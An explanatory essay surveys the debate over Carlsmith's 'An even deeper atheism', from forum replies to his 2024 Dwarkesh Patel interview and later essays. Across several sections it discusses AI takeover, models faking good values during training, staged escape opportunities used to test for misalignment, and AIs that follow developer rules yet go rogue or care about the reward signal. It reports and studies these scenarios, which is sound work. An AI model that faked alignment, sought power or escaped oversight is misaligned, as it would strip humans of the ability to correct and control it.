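Matthew Barnett replied on the EA Forum to the argument that other people are paperclippers, the same day Carlsmith posted it there. Barnett agreed that people should expect bad treatment if every powerful agent is indifferent to them. But he thought the argument rested on a stronger, false claim that adding powerful agents with different values is bad for us, and worse the more we add. If human values differ as much as Carlsmith supposes in the essay, this claim would make ordinary population growth bad for everyone already alive.

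Barnett doubts that he would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, though his share of the power would be ten times as large. He also isn't convinced that 8 billion humans would be harmed by living beside 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability, or beside 8 billion AIs that are on average nine times as powerful as a human. Humans would hold about a tenth of the power in either world. He makes exceptions for AIs that are warlike, stay outside human culture or naturally band together against humans, but he says that an argument against AI has gone wrong somewhere if it applies equally to babies.

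He posted the same comment on LessWrong, where another commenter replied that Carlsmith had a different worry, about what happens when Alice becomes dictator of the universe and fills the galaxies with whatever she likes best. The commenter argued that ordinary life doesn't push anyone's values to extremes. Practically nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and what Alice normally does doesn't tend to make Bob worse off. The commenter added that people also care about one another for their own sake, apart from a few who cooperate only while it benefits them. The commenter put these at about 1 percent of the population, thought that they already did plenty of damage, and dreaded a world in which they made up 90 percent.

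Barnett answered that Carlsmith does discuss ordinary selfishness, and that the world depends mostly on it anyway. As Adam Smith observed, bakers sell bread because it is in their interest. Barnett argued that if everyone became completely selfish, charitable giving might fall from about 3 percent of the economy to nothing, but people would still need laws and trade to get food. Barnett added that fraud is seldom profitable, because people will deal with one another again and cheats usually risk getting caught. The other commenter agreed about the baker but said that trade also needs people who keep their word when nobody is watching, and that swindlers succeed only because most people can be trusted.

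A third participant asked why population growth didn't trouble Barnett, given that he also doubted that humans would come to share the same values. He replied that more people bring more invention and trade, so each person has a smaller share of the world but more in absolute terms. He would rather live in an America with the values of the 1950s and four times today's income per person than in the America of the 2020s. The questioner thought that humanity could get rich more slowly and end up with a larger share for its present values. Barnett answered that without rapid technological progress, he expects to die before his values can shape anything permanent, and that he doesn't much care about living on through descendants.

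That answer shows that Barnett is asking what would be good for him during his life, while Carlsmith's argument concerns what the whole future would be worth, so Barnett's analogy proves less than it seems to. Population growth also adds people who are roughly one another's equals, none of whom can take everything. Barnett does show that agents with different values aren't necessarily bad for humans who have something to trade and laws that protect them. But Yudkowsky expects AIs so powerful that humans would have neither. Barnett says he would probably favor slowing AI down if he shared what he takes to be Yudkowsky's view, that human extinction is more than 90 percent likely.

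In the same EA Forum thread, Vasco Grilo questioned whether human extinction would make the future worthless. Neanderthals could have asked whether their kind would survive, and their extinction is hardly evidence that history went badly. For Grilo, what matters is whether anyone remains who wants to increase welfare and can do so. But he gives no reason to expect that the AIs replacing humans would care about welfare.

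### Included but not in charge

A LessWrong commenter imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether others starve. By the essay's definition, everyone there is a paperclipper to everyone else, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. The commenter concluded that people can sometimes do without control, as long as their values are included.

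The example works because each person's appetite has a limit. Let there be N people who each need an amount f of food, and let the AI be able to produce R. If

N × f ≤ R

everyone can have as much as they would if they ruled alone, and nobody has a reason to fight. Now suppose instead that everyone always wants more. An equal division gives each person R/N. A fight that all are equally likely to win gives a one-in-N chance of R, which is the same amount on average. Anyone who gets less out of each extra meal than out of the one before will still prefer to share. Someone who cares only about owning everything will not.

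So the example challenges the premise that a single agent will push the entire universe toward what it favors, and that everyone else must then lose. Carlsmith had considered the possibility that human wants can be fully satisfied in this way, and asked whether people could then give AIs wants like that too. But some people care about what others do with their share, and someone horrified by endless repetition of one pleasure may not be satisfied by having none of it nearby. The people in the example also have no reason to feed anyone who can't make trouble. If food ran short, the others would gain by leaving out the weakest. Each person's place in the bargain therefore depends on having some power to insist on it, which leads back to Carlsmith's proposal to treat alignment as a balance-of-power problem.

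Another commenter thought that humans could survive one another's extremes because their values point to each other. Suppose that Alice has unlimited power. Write S for how well a future satisfies her own concerns and U for how well it satisfies Bob, by his own standards. If Alice cares about Bob getting what he wants, she will try to maximize something like

V = S + wU

where w is how much she cares. In the extremal Goodhart argument, V and U were only correlated. Here U is part of V, and Alice loses something whenever Bob does. She doesn't need to share his tastes or even understand them in advance. As the commenter put it, "The tails don't come apart when they're tied together."

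This is a good answer to the fragility premise, since it explains how people could differ about nearly everything and still be safe with one another. It works only if w is large enough that Alice won't sacrifice Bob to her other concerns, and if she still cares about him after becoming vastly powerful and thinking everything through. The commenter found that plausible "if you pick the right human," but not obvious. Someone could also try to build an AI with the same kind of concern for what people want. It wouldn't need an exact copy of human values, but its makers would still have to give it that concern and make sure it lasted.

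Other readers attacked the same premise on mathematical grounds. One objected that the argument compares V with a person's true values, U, when no such thing exists, because values aren't "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls." Anyone who wants to extract them has to choose a theory first, including a rule for handling a person who says different things on different days. Another thought that a sensible optimizer would know its idea of the good was unreliable in unfamiliar territory, and would go there only slowly and carefully. These replies weaken the formal argument, which assumes both a definite U and an incautious optimizer. They are less reassuring about what will happen, because people can be horrified by a future without having a definite U, and nothing forces a powerful agent to be careful.

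One commenter also doubted the premise that human values differ, suggesting that people's moral theories mostly justify judgments they have already made by instinct. People disagree sharply in surveys about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but the commenter guessed that they would act much more alike in a job where they regularly had to make that choice. A human who became superintelligent might then revise their theory to fit their instincts, and turn out less strange than the theory implied. The commenter offered this as a possibility, and it needs testing. Even if it holds for work such as emergency medicine, it may not hold for decisions about how to arrange galaxies, which nobody has experience making.

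### Nobody at the wheel

The deeper atheist ends up trusting nobody except their present self. One commenter wouldn't trust even their own present self with unlimited power, for two reasons. The first was that power corrupts, and the commenter couldn't be sure of being an exception. The second was that such power would demand philosophical progress, and the commenter knew of no way to make it except together with many peers of roughly equal power, whom a person with unlimited power would not have.

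Others developed the first reason. One, citing Lord Acton, suggested that people are moral partly because they are fragile. The golden rule works among people who might all fall into misfortune and suffer for what they do to others, so a person with godlike power might reach conclusions that would horrify their earlier self. Another was willing to bet that some people could have been trusted with absolute power, but thought that nobody could have identified them in advance. A third said that a ruler who keeps learning will gradually become unlike the person people originally trusted. A ruler prevented from learning would decide in the thousandth year of her reign exactly as she did at the start, but would cope badly with new problems or enemies.

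This objection challenges the conclusion but not the premises. If value is fragile and power will concentrate, distrusting oneself as well as everyone else only makes the outlook worse. But it does remove the temptation to seize control, because the reasons for distrusting others no longer justify trusting oneself with power instead. Carlsmith, who never endorsed the position, would presumably welcome that.

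The reviewer who returned to *An even deeper atheism* two years later still hadn't settled on a reply, but valued having the argument stated openly so that people could work out an answer together. Carlsmith had a similar hope. He wrote that if small differences between humans turn out not to ruin the future, the reason might also help people judge how dangerous the differences between humans and AIs will be.

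## Carlsmith's 2024 interview on trusting AIs and controlling the future

Carlsmith faced several of these objections again when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about the series. The Dwarkesh Podcast released the two-and-a-half-hour interview, Patel's *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, on 22 August 2024. Carlsmith's website lists only one appearance on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, and it came before the series. In that episode, *#152* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), published on 19 May 2023, the host Rob Wiblin mostly asked him about philosophical puzzles, such as whether we live in a computer simulation. They spent about the last thirteen minutes on the case for thinking that advanced AI will seek power.

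Patel told Carlsmith he was unsure about the basic argument for fearing AI and challenged it for most of the first hour.

### What an AI's good words prove

Patel begins by noting that OpenAI's GPT-4 can explain why nobody should turn the galaxy into paperclips. He asks what would have to happen for a system like that to take over and do something just as worthless.

Carlsmith says he worries about AIs that understand their situation and choose between plans. He uses "values" to mean the criteria that determine which plan an AI follows. What an AI says may not reflect those criteria, because developers train it to say the right things. The training method, gradient descent, adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little until the output is what the developers want. If the model doesn't give the right answer, Carlsmith says, "you crank it until it does." Agreeable answers therefore show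 that training shaped the answers, but they are much weaker evidence of what the AI would do with a real chance to take power, which nobody can safely test.

Patel replies that children acquire values in much the same way. Parents punish them for saying things that offend the family's culture, and over time the children become like their parents. He also suggests giving the AI fake opportunities to take over and training it to refuse them. He compares this to teaching a child not to beat up a sibling, since a child who learns that doesn't grow up to shoot strangers.

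Carlsmith asks his interviewer to imagine waking up as an adult and finding that Nazi children are training him to be a good Nazi soldier or butler. He could read their rules and understand them perfectly without agreeing with them. If the children staged an obviously fake chance to defect to the Allies, his refusal would tell them very little about what he would do with a real one.

Patel objects that this adult was already intelligent and had opposing values when the training began. An AI starts out stupid, so he thinks the better comparison is a toddler whom the Nazi children bully for years, and he admits that in the toddler's place he might end up a Nazi. He also says that he would despise his trainers' values, but sees no reason why an AI would. He suggests the AI might be more like a child raised in a religion who wants to keep going to church. Carlsmith grants that it could be, and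 imagines an AI at confession, admitting to thoughts of takeover and begging for more gradient descent. He says much of the hope is that developers never face an AI that is already smart, has very different values, and knows that it is in training.

Carlsmith and Patel disagree mainly about timing. If an AI's values settle close to ours before it understands enough to hide different ones, Patel's comparison is better. Talking to the finished model won't reveal whether its values settled first. Carlsmith complains that there is hardly any science of what motivates these models, and he hopes for better tools, including ways of looking inside a model to see how it reaches its answers. He also hopes to use AIs in what he calls a "sweet spot," capable enough to do useful safety research but too weak to take over. He is much more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky, but he says developers would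 have to try very hard and will be tempted to use their computing power on the next model instead.

Carlsmith also lists five kinds of motive that training might produce. An AI might want something too strange for humans to recognize. It might value for its own sake something that was merely useful during training, such as curiosity or power, or it might care about the reward signal itself. It might have a distorted version of a human idea like helpfulness. Or it might sincerely follow the rules its developers wrote and discover that the best way to follow them is to go rogue. Patel rightly answers that if he had already put the risk at 10 percent, a list of the possible motives shouldn't raise his estimate. Carlsmith says he mostly wanted to give some idea of what the motives might be, and that much of the worry comes from our ignorance of them.

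Like some of the forum readers, Patel wonders whether intelligence leads to goodness by itself. He reports hearing from researchers that raw models, not yet trained to be helpful and harmless, are oddly reluctant to help make a bomb. Carlsmith says it would be very interesting if AIs trained in all sorts of ways "keep acting like bourgeois liberals," but he expects them to be malleable, so that one pushed toward evil will become evil. The researchers' reports are weak evidence against him. A raw model has learned to continue human writing, in which people often refuse such requests, so it may only be imitating them.

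Patel also asks whether the moral progress of human societies is evidence for moral realism. Carlsmith thinks it is very weak evidence, because anyone at the end of a long process of moral change will find it easy to conclude that "the arc of history bends towards me."

### Control and gentleness

If good behavior proves so little, developers have a reason never to stop testing their AIs. Patel finds this disturbing. He compares a developer who lets an AI believe it can escape, and counts it as misaligned if it tries, to Mao, who invited people to criticize his government during the Hundred Flowers Campaign and then purged those who did. Carlsmith agrees that people should notice how easily such comparisons come to mind. He also thinks victims of an invasion can feel justified in doing a great deal to defend themselves, but that developers have less excuse because they are creating the thing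 they fear, and may be doing so carelessly.

Patel compares attempts to control the future as a whole to Stalin's forced collectivization of farms, which killed millions and nearly brought down the Soviet government. Patel says collectivization made no practical sense, but the ideology required it because the Bolsheviks thought the capitalism of the kulaks, the richer peasants, would otherwise overwhelm what they were building. He suspects something similar of people who work on AI alignment. They say they only want to stop an AI from killing everyone, but he suggests that underneath they distrust history and want to stop it from taking its course.

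Carlsmith concedes that people often confuse preventing AIs from killing people with deciding where the future eventually goes, and says he wrote the series partly in response to this worry. The first goal is self-defense, which almost everyone accepts as a reason to use force, while the second is much harder to justify. This answer is good as long as the goals stay separate, but deep atheism tends to join them. Anyone who believes that every agent with different values will ruin the future once it has the power can describe almost any grab for control as self-defense. The Bolsheviks, for example, thought they were defending something. Carlsmith rejects the search for the right dictator. He wants people to gain power together, in a way that satisfies many different values and has no single point of failure.

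Carlsmith restated this more compactly in a lecture to the Stanford class on 1 October, six weeks after the interview came out, laying out how mistrust leads to tyranny. If the future will be good only when the agents who run it share your values, you try to make sure that they do. But if you are an anti-realist, you can't claim any special authority for those values, and you are imposing them on people who don't exist yet.

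In the lecture, he answers that ordinary ethics already has rules for this. It allows people to change someone's values through rational debate but not through brainwashing. You may not interfere with a neighbor's backyard hobby because you find it worthless, but you may stop the neighbor from torturing someone there. He also thinks that some influence over future values is fine, and that people should be proud of eradicating smallpox even though it was natural. In the interview, he adds that AI developers shouldn't build a religion, or any other factual belief, into an AI if they would like to find out whether it is false.

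Patel also asks whether discomfort about reshaping an AI's mind might be like environmentalists' dislike of nuclear power, a gut reaction that set back the fight against climate change. Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that people might treat AIs kindly and give them freedom, and that the AIs might take advantage of this and kill them. That is why he opened the series with Treadwell, who carried no bear mace and put no fence around his camp. But Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Treadwell was wrong to care about bears. He says that "enemy soldiers have souls" and that people still have to fight them.

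Unlike a fence against a bear, however, precautions against AIs may harm the AIs themselves. But the staged escapes that reminded Patel of Mao are among the few ways to learn whether an AI is dangerous. Carlsmith says people must keep both concerns in view, but in the interview he gives no rule for cases where they conflict.

### Whether competition would keep AIs in check

Patel trusts the American government to protect him because of its laws and incentives, whatever its officials privately want. Matthew Barnett similarly relied on laws and trade in the EA Forum thread. Patel therefore suggests letting many companies build AIs. Some AIs would turn out misaligned, but the aligned ones could help contain them, for instance by finding the weak points in every website before an attacker does. On this view, competition between AI companies, which many safety researchers fear, might protect the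 balance of power that Carlsmith wants.

Carlsmith also wants to spread power out, but he points out that the plan assumes somebody already knows how to make a good AI. If nobody does, the AIs will check one another's power while none of them acts for humans. Patel doubts that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would all fail. Carlsmith replies that if one failed, the others probably would too, because the companies use similar methods and lack the same knowledge, and one might even be running a model stolen from another. Carlsmith's argument is stronger, because ten companies give little more protection than one if they all make the same mistake.

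Laws are also not enough if AIs enforce them. Carlsmith imagines a civilization that has gradually handed over its police and courts to AIs, until humans no longer understand much of what is going on. He considers this somewhat safer than a sudden takeover by a single project, partly because people would have more time to react, but he wants to know far more about it before anyone tries it. He says that even among humans, free speech and democracy depend on citizens who value truth and are reasonably decent, and that these institutions wouldn't survive "arbitrarily vicious citizens." One of Barnett's critics had made much the same point about trade.

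In the Stanford lecture, Carlsmith explains why a deep atheist distrusts competition in general. Whoever has the most power wins, and power is different from goodness. A competitor can therefore improve its odds of winning by giving up a little goodness for a little more power, and after enough rounds of this the winners may not be good at all.

In the interview, Carlsmith gives his best reply to this argument, which is that some good things also make people powerful. Peaceful neighbors don't waste resources on fighting, liberal societies are productive and attract immigrants, and people like to trade with someone who is nice. He thinks competition of this kind helped shape human morality, so nature is "a little bit more on our side than you might think." But he doesn't expect these advantages to be enough against an opponent that only wants to spread.

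### What humans might owe AIs

Patel is most bothered that part of the plan for alignment sounds like enslaving a god. But if people don't enslave it, he says, the god will end up with most of the control. Carlsmith rejects the idea that these are the only choices, though he doesn't describe a third in detail. He notes that human slavery involves suffering and a lack of consent, which may or may not be present in an AI, and that AIs may not be moral patients (beings whose treatment matters for their own sake). But he objects to developers treating them purely as products, and in 2024 he knew of no company that had officially said what would make it stop. He can imagine people looking back in horror at having deleted and altered minds at will. He told the Stanford class that people would find current training methods repugnant if anyone used them on a human.

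Patel asks why Carlsmith sympathizes with the peaceful wishes of an AI that isn't conscious, since most people think such a thing can't be wronged. Carlsmith expects to keep caring a great deal about consciousness, but he is wary of resting all of ethics on a concept he finds so confusing. Biologists once explained life by a special force, the *élan vital*, and later discovered they didn't need it. Anyone who had decided that only things with this force mattered would have been in trouble. Consciousness might turn out to be similar, with no deep fact about whether a borderline creature has it.

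He also relies on a simpler rule, "being nice when it's cheap." Space holds so much energy and matter that anyone with limited wants could be very happy with a small share. Carlsmith would apply this rule to AIs and animals, and he hopes that AIs will treat him the same way, though he admits he isn't sure what justifies the hope. An AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to be nice in return unless it gains something, so he also recommends making civilization a good deal for AIs, to give them less reason to rebel.

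### Where Carlsmith stands now

Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its AI, Claude, a document that sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave (Forethought, *Joe Carlsmith*). He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). A LessWrong commenter on the post asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company when he might have to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives." This is a reason for some caution when he is hopeful about AI, though he was hopeful in much the same way before he took the job.

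Carlsmith gave his fullest recent answer on trust just before he started there, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). The essay is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that current training methods will give AIs strange drives, that the world such an AI most wants would be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent AI would get what it wants. Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible and grants, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile. But he denies that anyone needs to build an AI fit to rule the future. He thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that an AI can do this with imperfect values.

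Suppose that one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty," a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. This difference makes the second AI dangerous only if the AI encounters one of those cases and the difference leads it to grab power. Carlsmith compares this with recognizing cats. A program can label unfamiliar photographs correctly even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong, but the same small error might matter much more if the program had to create the most catlike image possible.

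This is how he avoids the extremal Goodhart argument. An AI that uses honesty as a filter rejects dishonest plans and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, so it doesn't have to look for the most honest act possible. It would refuse to lie today even if refusing meant telling five lies later. It isn't trying to bring about an honest world, so honesty gives it no reason to want power.

But people will also want AIs to pursue long projects, such as earning money over ten years, and power is useful for those. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. If the AI gives too little weight to the rule against lying, it will break the rule for a big enough prize. If it gives the rule too much weight, it may become so afraid of breaking it that it is no longer useful. Carlsmith considers these problems serious, but he thinks they are easier to manage in moderately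 capable AIs, which have fewer ways to take over. He hopes those AIs will help align their successors.

He has also moved a little closer to Patel's view of what counts as evidence. In the essay he says that AIs learn human concepts such as honesty very early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the AIs want. He also says that anyone who treats a chatbot's bad behavior as a sign that alignment is hard should learn something from its good behavior too, especially in situations unlike those in its training. The example of the Nazi children still troubles him, because none of this helps if the AI is deliberately faking. He calls relying on superintelligent AIs with alien motives "extremely scary" and says people should try very hard to avoid it.

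Carlsmith returned to the subject twice in early 2026. In January he argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. An AI will have no adequate instructions on those questions, and people will have to trust how it thinks. *Joe Carlsmith's Substack* also lists a March essay on restraining AI development for safety.
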